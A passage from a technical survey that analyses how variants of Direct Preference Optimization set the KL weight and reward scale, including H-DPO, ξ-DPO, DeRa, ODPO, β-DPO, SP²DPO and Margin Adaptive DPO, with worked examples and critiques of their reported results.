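The logistic DPO loss starts at log 2 with half of its maximum gradient, so Cho's argument that ordinary DPO learns very little because its loss is nearly zero from the start does not apply to it. The argument does apply to the hinge version he analyzes, max(0, γD_ref − βD), which is exactly zero when γ = β and the two models agree. With γ = β, this hinge loss is also β times the large-β limit of Kruzhilov's normalized loss, so Cho's argument fits that extreme better than DPO at β = 0.1.

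When γ = 0, the loss doesn't depend on the reference model, as in SimPO. Cho notes that nothing in the loss then limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

A derivation for these two coefficients comes from Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, who call their method H-DPO. The KL divergence from the reference is a cross-entropy minus the policy's own entropy. H-DPO multiplies the entropy by an extra coefficient α and maximizes

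E[r] + αβ H(π) − β H(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) the cross-entropy. Repeating the DPO derivation gives the loss

−log σ(αβD − βD_ref).

This has the same form as Cho's loss, with αβ in place of his β and β in place of his γ. The best policy for a given reward is proportional to

π_ref^(1/α) exp( r/(αβ) ).

With α = 1 this is the usual formula. With α below 1, the exponent sharpens the reference even when responses have equal rewards. If two such responses have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, α = 0.5 raises the probability of the more likely one to 0.69.

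H-DPO therefore lets a developer make the policy more concentrated without changing the penalty on text that is unlikely under the reference. However, α and β still appear as a product inside the exponential, so lowering α also makes the policy respond more strongly to rewards. The loss gradient has the prefactor αβ, so α affects the step size under SGD just as β does. In Cho's version, β also affects the step size in this way, while γ affects the weights of pairs without appearing in the prefactor. Dividing either loss by its coefficient on D would remove the prefactor.

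### The ratio margin in ξ-DPO

Fan and colleagues remove β altogether. They start from SimPO's average log-probabilities per token. If a_w and a_l are these averages for the chosen and rejected responses, ξ-DPO uses the ratio

m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|.

Multiplying both averages by β would scale the numerator and the denominator equally, so β cancels. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the square of LeakyReLU(ξ − m), where m is the ratio and ξ is its target. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so pairs that have passed the target have almost no effect.

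For example, averages of −0.8 and −1.2 nats per token give a ratio of 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. Averages of −0.2 and −0.3 give the same ratio, although their difference is a quarter as large. During training, the software treats the denominator as a constant, which divides each pair's gradient by |a_w + a_l|. The second pair, whose responses are more probable, therefore has four times the gradient of the first. Fan and colleagues note that this rescaling can change how much each pair contributes to a batch.

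ξ also affects the step size. The initial gradient of an unfinished pair is proportional to ξ − m, so a higher target produces larger steps under SGD. A pair with a ratio of zero has 2.6 times the gradient at ξ = 0.9 that it has at ξ = 0.35, both of which are values from the paper.

Fan and colleagues choose ξ from the distribution of ratios in the initial model. They use the 95th percentile for datasets whose responses are close in quality and the 99.9th for the others. For one dataset, moving the percentile between 90 and 95 changed the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 56.4 to 57.5 percent. This makes tuning easier, but the developer still has to decide which kind of dataset they have. Fan and colleagues judge this by the strength of the reward model that selected the pairs.

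On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO in all four of Fan and colleagues' comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.3 points. It's unclear how much of this comes from removing β. In an ablation, replacing LeakyReLU with a plain square, which pulls well-separated pairs back toward the target, cut the win rate from 57.5 to 21.7 percent. The change from a logistic to a squared loss also matters. Fan and colleagues say this change preserves the optimum, but the two losses fit different gaps to the same votes, as the IPO example shows. Because the loss has no reference model, ξ can't serve as a KL weight.

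### Changing the KL weight after training

These losses all fix their coefficients before training. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, change the KL weight while the model generates text. Their method, DeRa, uses the formula for the best policy. If π is the best policy at a KL weight of β, its probabilities are π_ref exp(r/β), up to a constant. At a KL weight of β/c, the exponential is raised to the power c. The best policy for the new weight is therefore proportional to

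π_ref^(1−c) π^c,

a geometric mixture of the two models. The formula needs no reward values, because the reward is already contained in the ratio π/π_ref.

Setting c = 0 gives the reference policy, and c = 1 gives the trained policy. Values between 0 and 1 correspond to a larger KL weight than the one used in training, and values above 1 to a smaller one. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal odds, and training at β = 1 changes the odds to 4 to 1. Then c = 0.5 gives odds of 2 to 1, which are optimal for β = 2, and c = 2 gives odds of 16 to 1, which are optimal for β = 0.5.

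For a DPO model, the mixture multiplies every log-ratio gap by c while the KL weight becomes β/c, so the implicit reward margin βΔ stays the same. Retraining at β/c would instead change the gradients, the pair weights and, for a neural network, the rewards that the policy can represent. Comparing a retrained model with a mixture at the same nominal KL weight would therefore show how much of the effect of changing β comes from a different fit. The mixture can't repair a poor fit, because it keeps the reward the original run learned.

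Liu and colleagues suggest adjusting the KL weight for individual users, prompts or tasks. They also report that DeRa can identify promising KL weights before a developer retrains a model. However, DeRa needs output from both the reference model and the trained model to generate each token.

The same formula explains how a small β can amplify a difference between two models. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) introduces Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), which teaches a model to follow written feedback, such as a request to leave emojis out of work emails. The original model, π⁻, writes the rejected response. The same model, prompted to revise its answer to follow the feedback, is the second policy, π⁺, and writes the chosen one.

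Stephan and colleagues show that such pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with log(π⁺/π⁻) as the reward. With π⁻ as the reference, the best DPO policy is proportional to

π⁻ (π⁺/π⁻)^(1/β).

This is the DeRa mixture with c = 1/β. At β = 1 the trained model reproduces π⁺, and at β = 2 it is the normalized geometric mean of π⁺ and π⁻. Below 1, it exaggerates the differences between π⁺ and π⁻, so it goes beyond the revised answers. If a response is twice as likely under π⁺ as under π⁻, its probability under π⁻ is multiplied by 2 at β = 1 and by 1,024 at β = 0.1, before normalization. A β of 1, well above the usual default, therefore suits a developer who only wants the model to imitate its revised answers.

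### Mixing one token at a time

The mixture formula applies to whole responses, and its normalizing constant is a sum over all possible responses, which is too large to compute. DeRa therefore approximates the mixture token by token. At each step it adds 1 − c times the reference model's logits (the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities) to c times the trained model's logits, then samples the next token from the softmax of the sum.

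DeRa's token-level formula is exact for a one-token response and whenever c is 0 or 1. For longer responses, it generally differs from the exact mixture, which has one normalizing constant per prompt. The token-level formula normalizes at every step, and the product of these constants depends on the tokens chosen so far. Choosing the next token exactly would require multiplying its mixed probability by a sum over all continuations, which DeRa leaves out.

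Suppose responses have two tokens, and the reference and trained models both choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A, the models also agree on the second token. After B, the reference model gives each of two possible second tokens a probability of 0.5, while the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

| c | Probability of starting with B, exact mixture | Token-level mixture |
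|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At c = 10, which would reduce a KL weight of 1 to 0.1, the exact policy nearly always starts with B because the response with the highest implicit reward begins that way. The token-level version can't account for this because the two models give the first token the same probabilities. The error is small when c is close to 0 or 1, or when training has changed all continuations by similar amounts. It can become large when c is well above 1 and an early choice determines which rewards are still attainable.

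## Setting the reward scale with information beyond the preference labels

A preference label records which response a labeler chose, but not how much better it was or how hard the choice was. The labels therefore measure reward differences only relative to the labelers' noise. Repeated labels, ratings, grades of preference strength and reward models can supply some of the missing information, and several methods build such data into the DPO loss. Even when the rewards are fully known, the developer still has to choose the KL weight, because it sets how much reward must be gained to justify one more nat of divergence.

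### Reward differences and noise scales

Suppose that 60 percent of labelers agree on one pair and 95 percent on another. The log-odds are 0.41 and 2.94, so at β = 0.1 the best-fitting gaps are 4.1 and 29 nats. If the dataset has only one label for each pair, a flexible policy has no finite best fit, and training pushes both gaps up without limit.

Estimating these targets takes many labels. With ten labelers per pair, all ten would agree on the 95 percent pair about 60 percent of the time, and a unanimous vote makes the best-fitting gap infinite again. A common remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side. Ten votes out of ten then count as 11 out of 12, which gives log-odds of 2.4 and a gap of 24 nats.

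People may agree more on one pair than on the other because its responses differ more in quality, or because labelers judge that kind of response more reliably. Even exact agreement rates can't distinguish these cases, but accurate quality ratings could. The table assumes a KL weight of 0.1 rating points per nat.

| What the ratings show | Reward differences (points) | Noise scales s (points) | β = λ/s | Best-fitting gaps (nats) |
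|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different quality gaps, same noise | 0.41 and 2.94 | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 4.1 and 29 |
| Same quality gap, different noise | 1 and 1 | 2.47 and 0.34 | 0.041 and 0.29 | 10 and 10 |

In the bottom row, the two pairs have different β values but the same KL weight. The better response leads by one point in each pair, which corresponds to 10 nats at this KL weight. The noisier pair needs a smaller β so that its weak majority still counts as a full point. Separate β values are therefore consistent with a single KL weight, provided that the data used to set them measure noise.

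Grades of preference strength don't clearly measure either the difference in quality between two responses or the noise in the labels. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, examined the grades in HelpSteer3, where several annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They held out one annotator at a time and kept the cases in which the others all chose the same response. The held-out annotator agreed 96.4 percent of the time when the others' average grade was 1.5 or lower, and every time when it was higher. Stronger grades predict agreement, but Khorasani and colleagues note that this could come from a larger difference in quality or from less noise.

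### Offsets inside the sigmoid

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use a score for each response, which may come from a classifier or a human rater. If the chosen response scores d points higher than the rejected one, the loss of their method, ODPO, is

−log σ( βΔ − α f(d) ),

where f is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the offset. In their main experiments f is the logarithm and α is 1.

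An offset changes the gap at which a pair's gradient falls to half its maximum. In DPO this gap is zero, while with an offset of 1 and β = 0.1 it is 10 nats. The pair therefore keeps a strong gradient for longer, but the loss still falls as the gap grows, so an offset doesn't give a pair with a single label a finite target.

With α = 1, the logarithmic offset makes the loss log(1 + d e^(−βΔ)), so a pair's gradient weight at the start of training is d/(1 + d).

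| Score difference d | Offset | Gradient weight at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

Score differences below 1 give a negative offset, so the loss treats the pair as mostly learned before training begins. In the experiment on movie reviews, a sentiment classifier scores negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore start with a weight of at most a third, and two with opposite sentiments start with a weight of a half to two thirds. Much of the offset's effect in this task may come from giving less weight to pairs with similar scores.

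Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on this task with ODPO and DPO, using 14 values of β, and plotted the share of positive reviews against measured KL. They counted the runs on the frontier, meaning those that no other run beat on both measures. ODPO accounted for all of these runs with 5,000 preference pairs, 66 percent with 7,500 and all with 10,000. In a similar test on reducing toxic text, ODPO's share was 100 percent with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57 percent with 10,000.

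Comparing runs by measured KL is a strength of this experiment, but the frontier share doesn't show how large the advantage is. On summarization, Amini and colleagues used human scores and a single β of 0.5. ODPO's win rates against DPO at five sampling temperatures were 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent. With just 100 prompts, only the 62 percent win rate is clearly above chance.

The offset leaves β unchanged, so it doesn't formally alter the KL weight or the noise scale, but it can still move the policy further from the reference policy. When Amini and colleagues raised the offset's scale α with β fixed at 0.5, both the reward and the KL divergence tended to rise, as they often do when β falls.

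### Separate coefficients for reward, strength and noise

Khorasani and colleagues combine an offset with a scale q(x) that differs between prompts. For a preference with strength grade k, the number inside the sigmoid is

( β₀Δ − τk ) / q(x).

They call this the whole-residual version because q(x) divides both the reward margin and the offset. Their other version divides only the margin, giving β₀Δ/q(x) − τk.

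In the whole-residual version, multiplying β₀, τ and q by the same number changes nothing. Setting τ to 1 makes one strength grade the unit of reward. β₀ then acts as the KL weight, in grades per nat, and q acts as the noise scale, in grades. β in ordinary DPO corresponds to β₀/q. Khorasani and colleagues use β₀ = 0.05 and τ = 1, so preferences with grades 1, 2 and 3 reach the half-gradient point at gaps of 20, 40 and 60 nats, whatever the value of q. In the other version, q = 2 would double these gaps.

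Khorasani and colleagues also ask when q could be determined from a single prompt's comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B with grade 1, B to C with grade 1, and A to C with grade 3. A's reward lead over C must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, but the grades don't add up in this way. They prove that such a mismatch determines q if the number inside the sigmoid is known for every comparison. If the grade for A over C were 2, the offsets would cancel along with the rewards, and any q would fit.

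Excluding records that compare a response with itself, such mismatches occur in only 12 of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3 and in none of those in the older HelpSteer2. Nearly every prompt has just one pair of responses.

Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate q for all prompts together. They train five preliminary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compute the margins on the prompts each policy has not seen. A small network then learns to predict q from the prompt, within a range of 0.5 to 2. It tends to predict a large q where the preliminary policy's margin falls short of the strength grade. The margin may fall short because the labels are noisy, the task is hard or the preliminary policy is wrong. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that q measures label noise.

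The paper's best results come from a version that also averages log-ratios over tokens. The table gives win rates against DPO for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, as judged by a reward model.

| Loss | q fixed at 1 | Learned q |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratios | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Averaged log-ratios | 56.6% | 65.3% |

With summed log-ratios, learning q made almost no difference, although the scales in that run came from a 1-billion-parameter model. With averaged log-ratios, learning q added nearly 9 points, and the policy with learned scales won 57.7 percent of direct comparisons against the one with q fixed at 1. This is good evidence that the learned scale helped that training run. But each result comes from one seed, and q can be useful without being a noise scale.

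### Comparing the strengths of two preferences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that people are bad at putting numbers on preference strength. Two annotators who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores. Their method, DPO-PoP, asks which of two preferences is the stronger one. If Δ_s is the gap on the stronger pair and Δ_w the gap on the weaker pair, the basic loss is

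−log σ( βΔ_s − βΔ_w ),

with the weaker pair's margin treated as a constant. The margin on the weaker pair thus serves as the offset for the stronger one. To keep training stable, Chittepu and colleagues compute this offset with a slowly updated copy of the policy and restrict it to a range from zero to a fixed maximum.

Unlike ordinary preference labels, these comparisons can cover different prompts. They still provide no unit of reward, because doubling every reward leaves the order of the differences unchanged. Only the maximum offset has a fixed size, and the developer chooses it.

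Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, using score differences to simulate the annotators' answers. When they matched every preference with two weaker ones, Llama-3.2-3B classified held-out pairs about 8 points more accurately than the closest baseline. It was also more accurate than DPO with the true score differences as offsets. Matching preferences at random gave lower accuracy but produced the implicit reward margins that correlated best with the score differences. Ranking responses correctly is therefore a separate goal from reproducing the size of their differences, and only the second goal bears on the reward scale.

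### Target values for the reward margin

A target gives a pair a finite gap even if the pair has only one label. The simplest way to set one is a squared loss,

( βΔ − κd )²,

where d is the difference between the two responses' ratings and κ converts rating points into units of implicit reward. The best gap is κd/β. With κ = 1 and β = 0.1, a difference of 2 points calls for 20 nats. The ratings determine how the gaps on different pairs compare with one another, and the developer still sets their overall size through κ/β. IPO's loss has the same form, except that its target is the same for every pair.

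Cal-DPO (2024) also pulls implicit rewards toward target values. Targets for single responses are harder to set than targets for pairs, because no policy can give every response to a prompt a positive log-ratio. The developer would first have to subtract a constant for each prompt, and can't tell from ratings on a common scale which constant the policy can match.

Another option is a soft label, which replaces the recorded vote with a probability t. The loss is then the same as for a pair on which a fraction t of labelers agree, so the best-fitting reward margin is the log-odds of t. Khorasani and colleagues tested soft labels in margin matching preference optimization (MMPO). They set t = σ(γk) for grade k, which makes the target reward margin γk. They tried γ between 0.3 and 2.2 and selected 2.2. Dividing the reward margins by β = 0.05 gives target log-ratio differences of 44, 88 and 132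 nats for the three grades.

MMPO won 49.1 percent of comparisons with DPO for a 1-billion-parameter model and 45.8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. This is a weak test of calibration because the selected targets are so large. A grade of 1 gives t = 0.90, and a grade of 3 gives t = 0.999, which is almost the same as treating the label as certain. At the start of training, the gradients were therefore between 80 and 100 percent of DPO's. The selected γ was also the largest value tried.

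### A separate beta for each batch

β-DPO changes the coefficient itself, but it doesn't use any information beyond the policy's own gaps. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* describes it, the coefficient for a batch with average gap Δ̄ is

β_batch = β [ 1 + m( Δ̄ − h₀ ) ],

where h₀ is a threshold and m lies between 0 and 1. β-DPO also samples the pairs in each batch so that those with gaps far from the threshold are less likely to count.

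The formula raises β when the policy already separates the pairs in a batch well. β_batch is better understood as a rule for adjusting the gradient to the state of training. It can't be a noise scale, because the average gap grows during training while the labels stay the same, and the same pair would get a different β in a different batch. The rule can also give a negative β. With β = 0.1 and m = 0.5, an average gap 3 nats below the threshold gives β_batch = −0.05, and training then makes the chosen response less likely relative to the rejected one.

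Published results for β-DPO vary widely. It was the strongest baseline in *Margin Adaptive DPO*'s experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts. In experiments by Khorasani and colleagues, who did not exhaustively retune the baselines, it won only 24.5 percent of comparisons with DPO for the 1-billion-parameter model and 8.7 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model's responses were more than twice as long with β-DPO as with DPO.

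The difference may arise because m multiplies a gap in nats, and gaps tend to vary more for longer responses. Khorasani and colleagues used m = 0.2, a running average as the threshold and a lower limit of 0.001 on β. With these settings, an average gap 10 nats above the threshold would triple β, while one 5 nats below it would reduce β to the limit. A value of m that works for short summaries could therefore make β unstable for long answers.

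Mallows-DPO, also from 2024, instead scales the coefficient by an estimate of how much people's preferences on a prompt vary. The scaled coefficient is closer to a noise scale, although its usefulness depends on how well the estimate matches real disagreement.

### A separate beta for each pair

In SP²DPO, He and colleagues have language models compare the two responses in each pair before training. The models estimate the magnitude of the difference and their confidence that the label is justified, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient for the pair is

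β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 × magnitude × confidence.

The confidence term fits the interpretation β_i = λ/s_i, since a doubtful label suggests a large noise scale, which calls for a small β. The magnitude term doesn't fit, because a larger difference in quality should lead to a larger gap, not a smaller noise scale. Suppose two pairs each have a confidence of 1, with magnitudes of 0.2 and 0.8 and true reward differences of 1 and 4 noise scales. Their coefficients are 0.084 and 0.246, so the best-fitting gaps are 12 and 16 nats. With a single β, the second gap would be four times the first.

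He and colleagues justify the formula by its effect on updates, since they want important and reliable pairs to count for more. They prove that no fixed weights on the pairs can reproduce this effect throughout training, although near the start, giving each pair its own β_i has almost the same effect as weighting it in proportion to β_i.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The combined version of SP²DPO uses three language models with three prompts each.

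| Model | DPO, best of three β | Random β for each pair | SP²DPO, combined | SP²DPO, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% | 39.4% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.6% | not reported | not reported | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 32.0% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

The combined version beat random coefficients by 0.8 to 2.2 points on all three models with results for both, so the ratings seem to contain useful information. It did not beat DPO with a single well-chosen β on any of those three models. The best setting beat that DPO baseline on two of the four models, but He and colleagues selected it on AlpacaEval 2 itself from at least nine candidates, compared with three for DPO.

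Kruzhilov's normalized loss divides the loss by a single β. Dividing each pair's loss by its own β_i instead would remove the difference in the pairs' initial weights. If the advantage over random coefficients then disappeared, it probably came from those initial weights.

### Weights from a reward model

*Margin Adaptive DPO* keeps one β and gives each pair a weight instead. It first trains a reward model on the preference data. If h is the reward model's margin in favor of the chosen response, the loss is −w(h) log σ(βΔ), with

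w(h) = σ(c·h)/σ(h) for h > −T, and w(h) = 1 otherwise.

The coefficient c is above 1 for close pairs, where the size of h is below a threshold T. It equals 1 when the size of h is T, and falls below 1 for clear pairs, where the size of h is above T.

According to the paper's analysis, the best margin is c·h. If 60 percent of labelers prefer the same response in a pair, h is 0.41, and at β = 0.1 the usual target gap is 4.1 nats. With c = 4 the target is 16 nats, the same as for DPO with β = 0.025 on that pair. Reading this as label noise requires assuming that close pairs are four times as noisy as the reward model implies. The paper gives no evidence for that, and its stated aim is to learn more aggressively from close pairs, so on those pairs the method in effect loosens the KL penalty.

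For clear pairs, the best margin is log( σ(c·h)/σ(−h) ) rather than c·h. The proof of c·h assumes that the formula with c applies to both possible labels, but a label that contradicts the reward model by more than T has a weight of 1. The best margin is therefore never more than log 2 below h. With h = 8 and c = 0.5, it is 7.98, whereas c·h would give 4. The damping of clear pairs is thus much weaker than the paper suggests.

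These targets also require many labels per pair, or a model that pools labels from similar pairs. With one label per pair and a flexible policy, w(h) is only a multiplier on the gradient. The table gives w(h) for c = 4.

| Reward model's margin for the chosen response | Weight |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 0.003 |

The weight increases a pair's gradient by at most about 40 percent when the reward model's ranking matches the label, but shrinks it to nearly zero for many pairs where the two differ. Much of the method's effect could therefore come from filtering out pairs whose labels look wrong.

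In the summarization experiment, a language model compared each pair of summaries in both orders. *Margin Adaptive DPO* reports the share of wins minus the share of losses. Its method led DPO by 31 to 35 points and β-DPO by 2 to 11 points, depending on the sampling temperature. A model trained with the weights applied only to close pairs led the untrained model by 80 to 83 points. The lead over the untrained model was 48 to 52 points with the weights applied only to clear pairs, and 42 to 45 points with DPO.

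These large differences fit the filtering explanation, because the weights on close pairs are the ones that suppress disputed labels. Running ordinary DPO on a dataset without those pairs would test this explanation. The paper covers one model family and one task, which it lists as a limitation.

### Arbitrary rating units

All methods that use ratings must convert rating points to units of reward. Switching from a ten-point to a hundred-point scale multiplies an offset equal to the score difference by ten. It adds 2.3 to every logarithmic offset, which is 23 nats at β = 0.1. The developer has to adjust the loss in either case. Amini and colleagues say that the right scaling can depend on the task.

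Khorasani and colleagues treat strength grades as evenly spaced, with the same difference between grades 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3, but they note that their test of annotator agreement doesn't establish this. If annotators use grade 3 only for very large differences, its offset is too small compared with the others.

### Miscalibrated reward models

A reward model trained on preference labels doesn't solve the problem of units. It uses the Bradley–Terry model with the noise scale set to 1, so its margins are estimated log-odds, like DPO's. It does give a finite estimate for pairs with a single label, because it pools the labels of similar pairs.

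A reward model's margin can set the wrong scale if the model is overconfident. If 80 percent of labelers prefer one response in a pair but the model predicts 95 percent, a loss that uses the model's margin as a target at β = 0.1 would aim for a gap of 29 nats between the two responses' policy-to-reference log-ratios, instead of 14. This is about the same as halving β. Calibrating the model on held-out labels can correct the average error, but correcting a model that is overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others requires enough labels for each kind of prompt.

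### Gains from larger updates

Offsets also enlarge the early gradient, so a method can beat DPO simply because it trains faster. With Khorasani and colleagues' offsets and q = 1, pairs of grades 1, 2 and 3 start with weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 in DPO. Because the increase affects all pairs, Adam would normally cancel most of it.

The cancellation was probably incomplete in these experiments. Khorasani and colleagues set Adam's stabilizer ε to 10⁻⁵, a thousand times PyTorch's default, and clipped gradients to a norm of 1. In a model with 8 billion trainable parameters, a gradient with that norm has a root-mean-square value of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per parameter, which is close to ε. Typical steps would be about half their full size, and smaller gradients would shorten them further. A loss with a larger gradient could therefore move the policy further in the same 150 updates.

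The tuning may also have favored the new methods. Khorasani and colleagues tried several learning rates and offset strengths for their losses but kept β fixed at 0.05 for the DPO baseline. Running DPO with other values of β and higher learning rates, then comparing it with the new methods at the same measured KL, would show how much of the improvement comes from the added information.
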